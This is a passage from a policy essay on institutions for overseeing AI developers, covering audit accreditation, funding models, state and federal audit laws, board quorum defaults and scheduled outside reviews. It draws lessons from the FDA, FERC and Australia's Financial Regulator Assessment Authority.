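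An unskilled or compliant audit firm could also fail to provide real oversight. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an accreditation programme with different grades and specialities, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors". Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals to oversee the auditors of American listed companies. The non-profit would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

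An independent verification organisation is a licensed group of experts that assesses whether an AI system meets set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an oversight body re-examine a random selection of the organisation's assessments, along with the most consequential ones and any that attract credible complaints. The paper also suggests hiding test cases in evaluators' ordinary work, which is equivalent to planting a fault.

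The shortage of evaluators may be a bigger obstacle than the rules. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of people who overlap heavily with the companies' staff and often share the staff's social circles and views about risk. Kwak expected cultural capture under these conditions. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people moving between companies and auditors. This would reduce conflicts of interest but shrink the pool further, at least at first.

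Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that test AI models, and Kalkar and colleagues work for evaluation organisations, so both groups have an interest in the market they describe. They disagree about priorities, however, as Kalkar and colleagues think current plans focus too much on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and neglect the systems that employers, schools and hospitals already use.

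### What legislatures have enacted

Kalkar and colleagues list five American state laws from 2026 that concern independent verification.

| Law | What it does | Must AI companies undergo an audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 797 (April) | Provides for a study of whether verification organisations would be useful | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (May) | Creates a pilot with up to five approved organisations | No, but a verified company may gain supporting evidence for civil cases |
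| Illinois SB 315 (July) | Requires yearly independent audits concerning catastrophic risks | Yes, large developers of advanced models, from 2028 |
| California SB 813 (September) | Lets the state designate qualified verification organisations | No |
| California AB 1405 (September) | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 | No |

Only Illinois will require companies to undergo audits, starting in 2028. California's designation scheme is weak by design, because it could create a list of well-qualified organisations that no developer has to hire.

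Two federal proposals go further. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an organisation licensed through the Commerce Department. A discussion draft from June would have the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) license the assessors, and would protect them from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That protection might persuade more firms to do assessments, but it could also leave the victims of a careless audit with nobody to sue, a problem the families of the Ali Enterprises workers have faced.

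### Who pays and what auditors see

At present, AI companies mostly choose their own evaluators, either inviting or hiring them, and so control the terms. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that could not get a top rating for its securities from one agency could try another, so agencies had a reason to be generous. In Gujarat, auditors reported pollution more truthfully under a package of reforms that included payment from a central pool.

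Kalkar and colleagues propose a law obliging AI companies to pay into a fund, with a separate administrator to choose, assign and pay the evaluators. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board already collects compulsory fees in this way. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a pooled fund, but would start with a contract between companies, which a company could leave when it faced an expensive halt. Brundage and colleagues say only that alternatives to payment by the audited company need urgent study.

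A trust funded by one company is a weaker alternative. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board depends on the company for further funding. Illinois requires auditors to be "financially independent" of the companies they audit, but how much that rule helps will depend on whether it bars them from taking fees from those companies.

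Outside evaluators have uneven access to AI developers. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have withheld details of their models and given evaluators very little time. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation business. Disagreements have already arisen over what the evaluators may publish.

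Employee-level access would greatly improve on the voluntary testing that government institutes rely on, if it covers the records of safety decisions as well as the models. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a bank supervisor also has independent funding and increasingly strong powers to use if the bank ignores a warning. An evaluator with employee-level access but no such powers can only report its findings, and the company may be able to end the arrangement.

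An auditor can also have a legal mandate and still not get the records it needs. When Michigan's auditor general asked for data about the software behind the state's unemployment benefits, the agency relied on an outside developer for it and failed to provide complete and timely records. Kalkar and colleagues want an arbitrator to settle disputes over access, and "insufficient evidence" to be a valid result that the auditor must publish. A company could then no longer get a favourable report by refusing to share records.

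## Designing AI safety bodies that keep their capacity

The founders of an AI safety body can decide in advance what will happen if its money stops, its members leave or a company refuses to open its records. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out that agencies need people who can test AI systems and monitor them afterwards, and funding that continues after a government announces its strategy. Their framework scores what official documents provide, not how well anyone enforces them. Founders face the same limitation, because a protection that looks sound in a statute may fail once a government or company wants it to. Regulators in other industries have already tried most of these protections.

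### Protected funding

Annual funding votes keep an agency answerable to elected politicians, but they also let those politicians weaken it by cutting its budget without changing its mandate. The House bill on the American AI centre, for example, would still leave the centre's funding to later votes in Congress. The main alternative is to charge fees to the regulated companies, which gives an agency a steadier income but risks giving the companies influence over it.

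The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, has tried both. Until 1992, taxpayers paid for its reviews, and decisions on new drugs commonly took two years or more. The 1992 Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the FDA charge drug companies and hire more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted deadlines, which are now ten months for most standard applications and six for urgent ones, with extra time for entirely new drugs. Companies now pay for about two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs.

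The fees largely solved the shortage of reviewers, but they favoured the work that companies wanted done. For the first ten years the FDA could spend them only on reviewing applications, so it needed other money to look for side effects in drugs already on sale. Congress began to relax this rule in 2002. An AI regulator that charged a fee for each model it reviewed might have plenty of staff to clear releases and few to monitor models in use.

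Deadlines may also have affected the quality of the reviews. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008, Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to later have serious safety problems than drugs approved at other times. Reviewers may have rushed, but difficult applications might also both take longer and carry more risk, and FDA staff disputed the data. The deadlines also require only a decision, so a reviewer with doubts can meet one by refusing approval.

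The fee law expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each renewal. The current version runs until September 2027. Drug companies therefore help set the terms of their own regulation. But they have a strong reason to want the law renewed, because they cannot sell a new drug until the FDA reviews it.

Funding a regulator through fees does not protect its staff from dismissal. In April 2025 the US health department began dismissing about 3,500 FDA employees. The department said it was sparing drug reviewers, but the fee law did not prevent the other dismissals. Funding from outside the annual budget likewise did not stop the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's own leaders from trying to shrink it.

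An AI regulator would be safer with a levy on every large developer, based on revenue or computing power and due whether or not the developer released anything. The regulator would then gain nothing by approving more models. Another useful safeguard comes from the FDA's law, which lets the agency collect fees only if Congress keeps up its own contribution. This discourages politicians from replacing tax money with fees, but if they cut their contribution anyway, the agency could lose both. The regulator would also need a reserve if only a handful of AI companies paid the levy. If five companies paid equal shares and one moved abroad, the regulator would lose a fifth of its income.

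### Fixed terms and empty seats

A fixed term lets a leader deliver bad news without being dismissed for it, and staggered terms prevent one government from replacing a whole board at once. But neither ensures that empty seats get filled. The Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members serve staggered terms, went more than five years without a quorum. The law lets members stay for up to a year after their terms end, and the last member left in 2019 when that extra year ran out.

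Allowing members to stay indefinitely after their terms end creates a different problem, because a government that likes such a member has little reason to nominate anyone else, and the member can keep the job only as long as the government does nothing. Members of the US Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, may remain until someone replaces them. Ellen Weintraub's term ended in 2007, but she stayed until President Trump dismissed her in 2025. The Commission lost its quorum a few months later when another member left.

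A better rule would name substitutes in advance. If a seat on an AI safety board stayed empty for 90 days, a senior career official or a retired judge from an approved list could fill it until the legislature confirmed a permanent member. The government could not then disable the board by delaying appointments. It might still prefer a friendly substitute to a nominee whom the legislature would question, so substitutes should also serve for a limited time. In the United States, constitutional rules on appointments would restrict who could serve.

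Fixed terms are also weak protection where the head of government can ignore them. In 2025 Trump dismissed Cathy Harris from the Merit Systems Protection Board about three years before her term ended. The Supreme Court had already held in 2020 that a president must be free to remove the single head of an executive agency, as *Structural Deregulation* notes. The Court considered removals again in 2026, in cases about Federal Trade Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter and Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook. An essay in The Regulatory Review argues that these rulings raise new questions about agency independence. An American AI safety body should therefore not depend on fixed terms alone.

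### Access, pay and secondments

With a legal right of access, an overseer doesn't have to rely on what a company chooses to show it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and its rules require operators to give them the same immediate access as regular employees. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators something similar, but they could withdraw those promises. An inspector with a legal right of access to an AI company could examine a model that the company uses only internally, before it has decided whether to release it.

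Inspectors with excellent access can still miss a serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The plant had resident inspectors throughout the years the damage developed. A right to access AI models would likewise be of little use to officials who could not interpret what they found.

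Higher pay is the obvious way to attract people who can do this work. In 1989 Congress let federal banking regulators set salaries outside the ordinary civil service scale. Public salaries will not match those at the leading AI companies, but a smaller gap may be enough for specialists who also value the work. But Bednar (2025) argues in the *Stanford Law Review* that an agency may struggle to hire expert and experienced staff as presidents tighten their control over it. For example, an engineer may turn down even a well-paid job if a political appointee can overrule the test results.

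Secondments, in which companies lend staff to an overseer for a year or two, bring in current knowledge more cheaply. Britain's Takeover Panel, which enforces the rules on company takeovers, has long borrowed staff from banks, law firms and accountants. Borrowed staff may stay loyal to their employers, especially as they expect to return to them. An AI safety body could bar them from cases involving their own company and require permanent staff to sign every important finding.

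A related safeguard is to limit the jobs inspectors can take after they leave. American law bars the senior examiner of a large bank from working for that bank for a year after leaving the regulator. A longer ban would be a stronger safeguard, but it would deter more recruits unless the regulator paid former inspectors during the ban.

### Duties to publish and to declare incapacity

A duty to publish prevents a government from hiding bad news, as critics fear has happened at the American AI centre. The law could require a summary of every evaluation within, for example, 60 days. Each summary would name the model and state how long the testers had, what they could not examine and whether the company changed anything. Some findings would help criminals if published. The overseer could give those to a legislative committee in confidence and say publicly that it had done so.

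A duty to declare incapacity covers cases in which there is nothing to publish. Accountants already have a similar duty when they cannot get enough evidence to judge a company's accounts. They issue a disclaimer of opinion, which states that they have reached no conclusion and explains why. An AI safety body could do the same for each of its tasks. If its last biologist left, it would have to announce within a month that it could no longer test models for help with biological weapons, and companies could not present its silence as a passed test.

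The people who must make such a declaration may not want to, because leaders rarely like to admit failure and a minister may press them not to. The law can reduce their discretion by setting a trigger that anyone can check, such as an empty specialist post or a missed share of major releases. Even an honest declaration may change nothing. The Government Accountability Office has disclaimed an opinion on the federal government's consolidated accounts every year for more than 25 years, largely because of problems at the Defense Department, and the warning has become routine. A declaration is more likely to matter if it has a legal consequence.

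### What happens when the overseer does nothing

One such consequence is stopping the activity that the overseer can no longer check. Every law that makes a company ask permission has a default for when the regulator doesn't answer. Either the company may go ahead once a deadline has passed (approval by default), or it has to wait (refusal by default). American law uses both, sometimes within the same agency.

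| Decision | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|
| FDA: selling a new drug | The drug stays off the market |
| FDA: starting a clinical trial of a new drug | The trial may begin after 30 days |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission: a new interstate gas pipeline | The company may not build it |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission: a new wholesale electricity rate | The rate takes effect after 60 days |
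| Environmental Protection Agency: a new chemical, before 2016 | The company could make it after 90 days |
| Environmental Protection Agency: a new chemical, since 2016 | The company must wait for a decision |

Approval by default does less damage where someone can reverse a mistake or another body also checks. A utility can repay customers if its rate turns out to be too high. A drug trial exposes fewer people than general sale does, and an ethics board must also approve it.

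For new chemicals, neither safeguard was reliable. Under the old rule, a chemical could go ahead unless the Environmental Protection Agency found grounds to intervene before the deadline, often with little safety data from the manufacturer. If the agency was short of staff, the public bore the risk. Since Congress reversed that default, the agency has often missed its deadlines, and manufacturers have complained about the delays. The agency is no less likely to fall behind, but companies now bear more of the consequences.

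The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission faced both defaults when it had no quorum from February to August 2017. Pipeline companies that needed its approval had to wait. New electricity rates would have taken effect without review, so just before the quorum lapsed, the commissioners gave their staff temporary power to suspend rates and make them refundable. Energy trade groups pressed for new members. The Merit Systems Protection Board lacked a quorum for more than five years, and the people waiting for its decisions were mostly individual employees with far less influence. The two cases differ in many other ways, but they suggest that a board is more likely to regain its quorum when a powerful industry needs its approval.

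Approval by default can also keep a case out of court. In 2014 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission split two to two over the results of an auction that set payments to New England's power stations, and the prices took effect automatically. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that it could not review them because the Commission had made no decision. Congress changed the law in 2018 so that people could challenge rates that take effect this way. Any AI law that treats silence as approval should, from the start, let people challenge those approvals in court.

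#### A model release and a board without a quorum

Neither American federal law nor the EU's AI Act makes developers wait for a regulator's approval before releasing a general-purpose model, so developers can currently release one even if the regulator does nothing. Suppose a country creates a five-member board to approve the most capable models, with a quorum of three and 60 days to decide, but only two seats are filled. A company submits a model, and the board's staff find that it gives a beginner useful help with a chemical weapon. The staff recommend changes, but the board can't vote on them because it lacks a quorum.

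Under approval by default, the company may release the model on 30 April and tell customers that it has completed the official process, although the staff's good work made no difference to the outcome. Under refusal by default, the company can't release the model until the board has a third member, however long that takes and even if the model turns out to be harmless.

Which default does less harm depends on the danger and the length of the wait. Suppose that before any testing there is a 5% chance that a model has a serious flaw, that a working board would stop 60% of such flaws, and that releasing a flawed model causes 100 units of harm. Waiting for the board then prevents 3 units of harm on average (0.05 × 0.6 × 100). If each month of delay deprives the public of half a unit of benefit, refusal by default is better as long as the board regains its quorum within six months. If a flaw would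 cause 1,000 units of harm, waiting is worthwhile for up to 60 months, slightly less than the time the Merit Systems Protection Board went without a quorum.

The default also affects how long the wait lasts. When a board's silence counts as approval, a company that dislikes oversight benefits from every empty seat. Treating silence as refusal removes that benefit and gives the company a reason to lobby for a working board, though it may instead lobby to repeal the requirement or to appoint members who will approve anything.

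#### Blocking an industry by starving its regulator

Refusal by default lets a government stop an industry without passing a ban. A government hostile to AI could block every new release by leaving the board's seats empty. A government that favoured one company could do the same once that company's latest model was approved, while rivals' models were still waiting. A foreign competitor would also benefit from the halt.

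A government could realistically disable an AI safety body by failing to nominate board members. This would be harder to fight in court than a written order, and even a written order can do harm before a court rules against it. In January 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop issuing permits for wind power projects, which many developers cannot build without them. By the time a federal judge ruled against the freeze in December 2025, projects had waited most of a year. If a government doesn't nominate members, opponents have much less to challenge, and a court cannot supply the missing votes.

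Approval by default would remove this weapon but give an equally useful one to governments and companies that want no oversight. A substitute decision-maker would be better. If the board had no quorum when its 60 days ran out, the law could pass the application to a panel drawn from other regulators and accredited auditors, which would have another 60 days to decide. In the first example above, the extra two months would mean a loss of 1 unit. Even if the panel stopped only 30% of serious flaws, half as many as the board, it would prevent a loss of 1.5 units and so still be worth using.

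The law could also limit refusal by default to releases that nobody can reverse. A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers, though it can't undo what people have already done with it. But once the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), other people can keep copies forever. Minor updates to approved models could go ahead after a short deadline, which would keep the board's workload manageable.

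In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there is adequate evidence that it is safe. They also recommend a national safety body with the independence and authority to produce that evidence and decide when use can begin. Older AI tools, such as facial recognition, were expensive to build and did one job each, so there were few enough for regulators to examine, but a new use of a general-purpose model requires only a new prompt.

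That strengthens the case for a pause but also makes a pause harder to enforce. Relins and Birks note that much of the adoption comes from individual practitioners. A regulator can see a new drug in a pharmacy, but it may never learn that an officer has asked a chatbot to summarise a witness statement. Their proposed body would also need to be able to reach a decision, since a pause that depends on evidence could last indefinitely if nobody had the money to collect that evidence.

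Refusal by default does not protect against capture. Three members who always side with the industry would make a quorum and could approve every model on time.

### Scheduled outside review

Someone outside an oversight body has to check whether it still does its job. Legislatures are supposed to do this, but Shipton, who chaired one of Australia's financial regulators until 2021, argues that parliamentary committees often pursue the political issue of the day and rarely assess a regulator's overall effectiveness. Shipton adds that a regulator is a monopoly. It can't lose customers to a competitor, as a badly run company may, so the pressure to improve has to come from outside review.

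A review scheduled by law takes place even without a scandal or a politician's interest. It can also reveal a slow decline that the overseer's own staff have stopped noticing.

#### Australia's Financial Regulator Assessment Authority

Australia created a permanent reviewer of this kind, the Financial Regulator Assessment Authority, in 2021. Parliament gave it three part-time members and a duty to report every two years on each of the country's two main financial regulators. These are the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which polices companies and financial markets, and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds. Parliament acted because a royal commission on misconduct in banking, led by Kenneth Hayne, had found that no independent expert regularly assessed the two regulators. According to Banking Day's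 *Financial Regulatory Assessment Authority bill passed*, Hayne thought parliamentary committees lacked the expertise to do this.

The Authority reported on ASIC in 2022 and on APRA in 2023. The 2023 report found that APRA's supervision of pension funds was generally effective, but that its preparations for dealing with a failing fund were much less developed. APRA could then correct this specific weakness before a fund collapsed.

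The reviews then stopped. In its 2023 budget, the Australian government announced that it would require them every five years instead of every two. That July, the Australian Treasury's *Effectiveness and capability review of APRA* (2023) announced that all three members of the Authority had resigned. The trade publication ifa reported that a 2023 bill included the longer cycle, but the change did not become law until 4 December 2025. For more than two years after the resignations, the statute still required a review of each regulator every two years, but the Authority apparently had no members to carry one out.

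The new law also allows the Authority to have no members between reviews. According to the FRAA website in August 2026, a new panel will take office before the next assessments, which are due by 30 June 2028, with reports every five financial years after that. Until then, the Authority has only a mandate, a website and a secretariat inside the Treasury. By the end of 2023 at the latest, it probably could not have carried out the reviews its statute required, which would make it hollow. Since December 2025 it has been closer to a body that is inactive by design, because Parliament has openly allowed the gaps.

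The Australian Government (2026) gave serious reasons for the change, arguing that less frequent reviews could be more comprehensive, would cost less, and would give the regulators time to act on one set of recommendations before receiving the next. Opposition Coalition senators replied that underperformance could now continue for five years before Parliament heard about it. They pointed to the collapse of two investment schemes, First Guardian and Shield, in which more than 12,000 Australians lost over A$1 billion in retirement savings.

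If a regulator begins to decline at a random moment, the next review is on average one year away under a two-year cycle and two and a half years away under a five-year cycle. Official estimates in a report by the Senate Economics Legislation Committee (2025) imply that the longer cycle saves about A$5.6 million over three years, followed by costs of about A$3.5 million over the next two, for a net saving of only roughly A$2 million. More frequent reviews would have been worth that money if they reduced the chance of a single A$1 billion loss by 0.2 percentage points.

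The statute governing Australia's Financial Regulator Assessment Authority (FRAA) bars it from assessing individual enforcement actions, regulatory decisions or complaints, according to the FRAA website. This protects regulators from a second body that might try to overrule them, but it also rules out the most revealing tests, such as reopening a sample of closed cases to see what investigators missed. The Authority also cannot make a regulator follow its recommendations.

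Whoever reviews an AI safety body should be able to retest models the body has already passed, even if the reviewer reports only the overall results. Shipton argues that failures often begin with governments and parliaments rather than regulators, so the reviewer should also examine whether the government has given the body enough money and authority. Because the field moves fast, reviews should take place at least every two years. To stop ministers from blocking a review by not appointing a panel, the law could automatically assign the review to the legislature's auditor if no panel is in place six months before the review is due to start.

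#### A commission every ten years

Judge and Awrey, in *The Administrative State, Financial Regulation, and the Case for Commissions*, propose reviewing the whole field instead of a single regulator. Congress would commit by statute to appointing a commission on finance every ten years. Each commission would map changes in the financial system, assess earlier reforms and identify new dangers. Such a review could catch a loss of capacity that the Australian model might miss, in which a regulator performs as well as ever but the industry has outgrown it.

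The commission would invite evidence, choose the most important issues, hold public hearings and publish a preliminary report explaining its choices. It might then consult on remedies and end with either recommendations or a comparison of the options. Judge and Awrey suggest a permanent staff to preserve knowledge between commissions and let Congress quickly set up an extra "off-the-shelf" commission after a crisis. They lean towards giving commissions the power to demand documents and testimony, but acknowledge that commissioners could abuse it.

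They support the idea with several American precedents. The National Monetary Commission prepared the way for the Federal Reserve, though the commission on the 2008 financial crisis played no key part in the reforms that followed. Their nutrition example suggests another benefit. Every five years a committee of doctors and public health officials publishes its advice on the official US dietary guidelines, and the government then writes the final version. Because both documents are public, readers can compare them and see where industry may have influenced the result. An investigator needs this kind of record to show that policy moved towards an industry.

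Judge and Awrey acknowledge that a commission can give bad advice, deepen party divisions or serve as an excuse to postpone a decision, and that it cannot make, change or enforce any law. A small commission of like-minded experts may agree easily, but on a contested subject its agreement may not persuade anyone else.

Ten years is also too long between reports on AI. A commission that reported in summer 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, would not report again until 2032. A three-year cycle would be better, with the permanent staff publishing a short update each year. Congress could still refuse to appoint the commissioners, or it could amend or repeal the statute that requires the reports.

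### What Congress could do

Freeman and Jacobs found that existing law gives agencies little protection from presidents. They propose that Congress write safeguards into statutes in advance and combine them with oversight after damage has begun. They expect little from laws that open government records and meetings to the public, which have limited reach and many exemptions.

The law creating an AI safety body could set a minimum number of qualified staff for each legal duty and give affected people a right to sue if staffing falls below it. Courts would then have a specific breach to examine instead of a long series of small management decisions. However, a fixed minimum could become a burden, because the agency might have to keep ten specialists in a type of test that nobody uses any more. The legislature could limit that risk by making the minimum expire unless an outside review confirmed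 it.

Freeman and Jacobs warn that all their proposals face serious political obstacles and have significant disadvantages. They doubt that law alone can stop a president determined to dismantle an agency, because courts are unwilling to check presidents and Congress is often deadlocked. They think only Congress can do that, by pushing back. A Congress controlled by the president's allies may not want to push back.

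Bednar suggests that presidents might still show restraint, because a president who weakens an agency's expertise also loses the means to carry out policies that depend on it. This could persuade a government that wants AI companies to follow its rules on security or exports, since it will need skilled people to check that they do, but it will not persuade a government that wants no rules.

### Which protections a hostile government could undo

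| Feature | Main cause of hollowing it guards against | How a hostile government could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Levy on developers | Loss of money | Reduce it by statute, or dismiss the staff it pays for |
| Fixed terms and automatic substitutes | Loss of leadership | Dismiss members where courts allow it, or appoint loyal ones |
| Legal right of access | Loss of understanding | Leave the inspectors' posts empty |
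| Technical pay and secondments | Loss of understanding | Freeze hiring, or overrule specialists until they leave |
| Limits on moving to industry | Capture | Grant exemptions |
| Duties to publish and declare incapacity | All causes, by exposing them | Classify findings, or publish very little |
| Refusal by default | Loss of leadership or staff | Appoint members who approve everything, or repeal it |
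| Scheduled outside review | Capture and loss of understanding | Appoint no reviewers, or lengthen the cycle |

A government could undo most of these protections without asking the legislature, simply by failing to hire inspectors, appoint reviewers or write reports. Refusal by default is harder to defeat through neglect, because it takes effect when nobody acts. It works best with a substitute decision-maker, so that an inactive board doesn't block everything, and an outside reviewer, who can notice if the board approves everything.

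A government that controlled the legislature could repeal any of these features. But repeal requires a public vote, so people would at least know that the protection was gone. A government that wants to avoid that vote will probably start with appointments, so the rules for filling vacancies deserve as much care as the members' powers.
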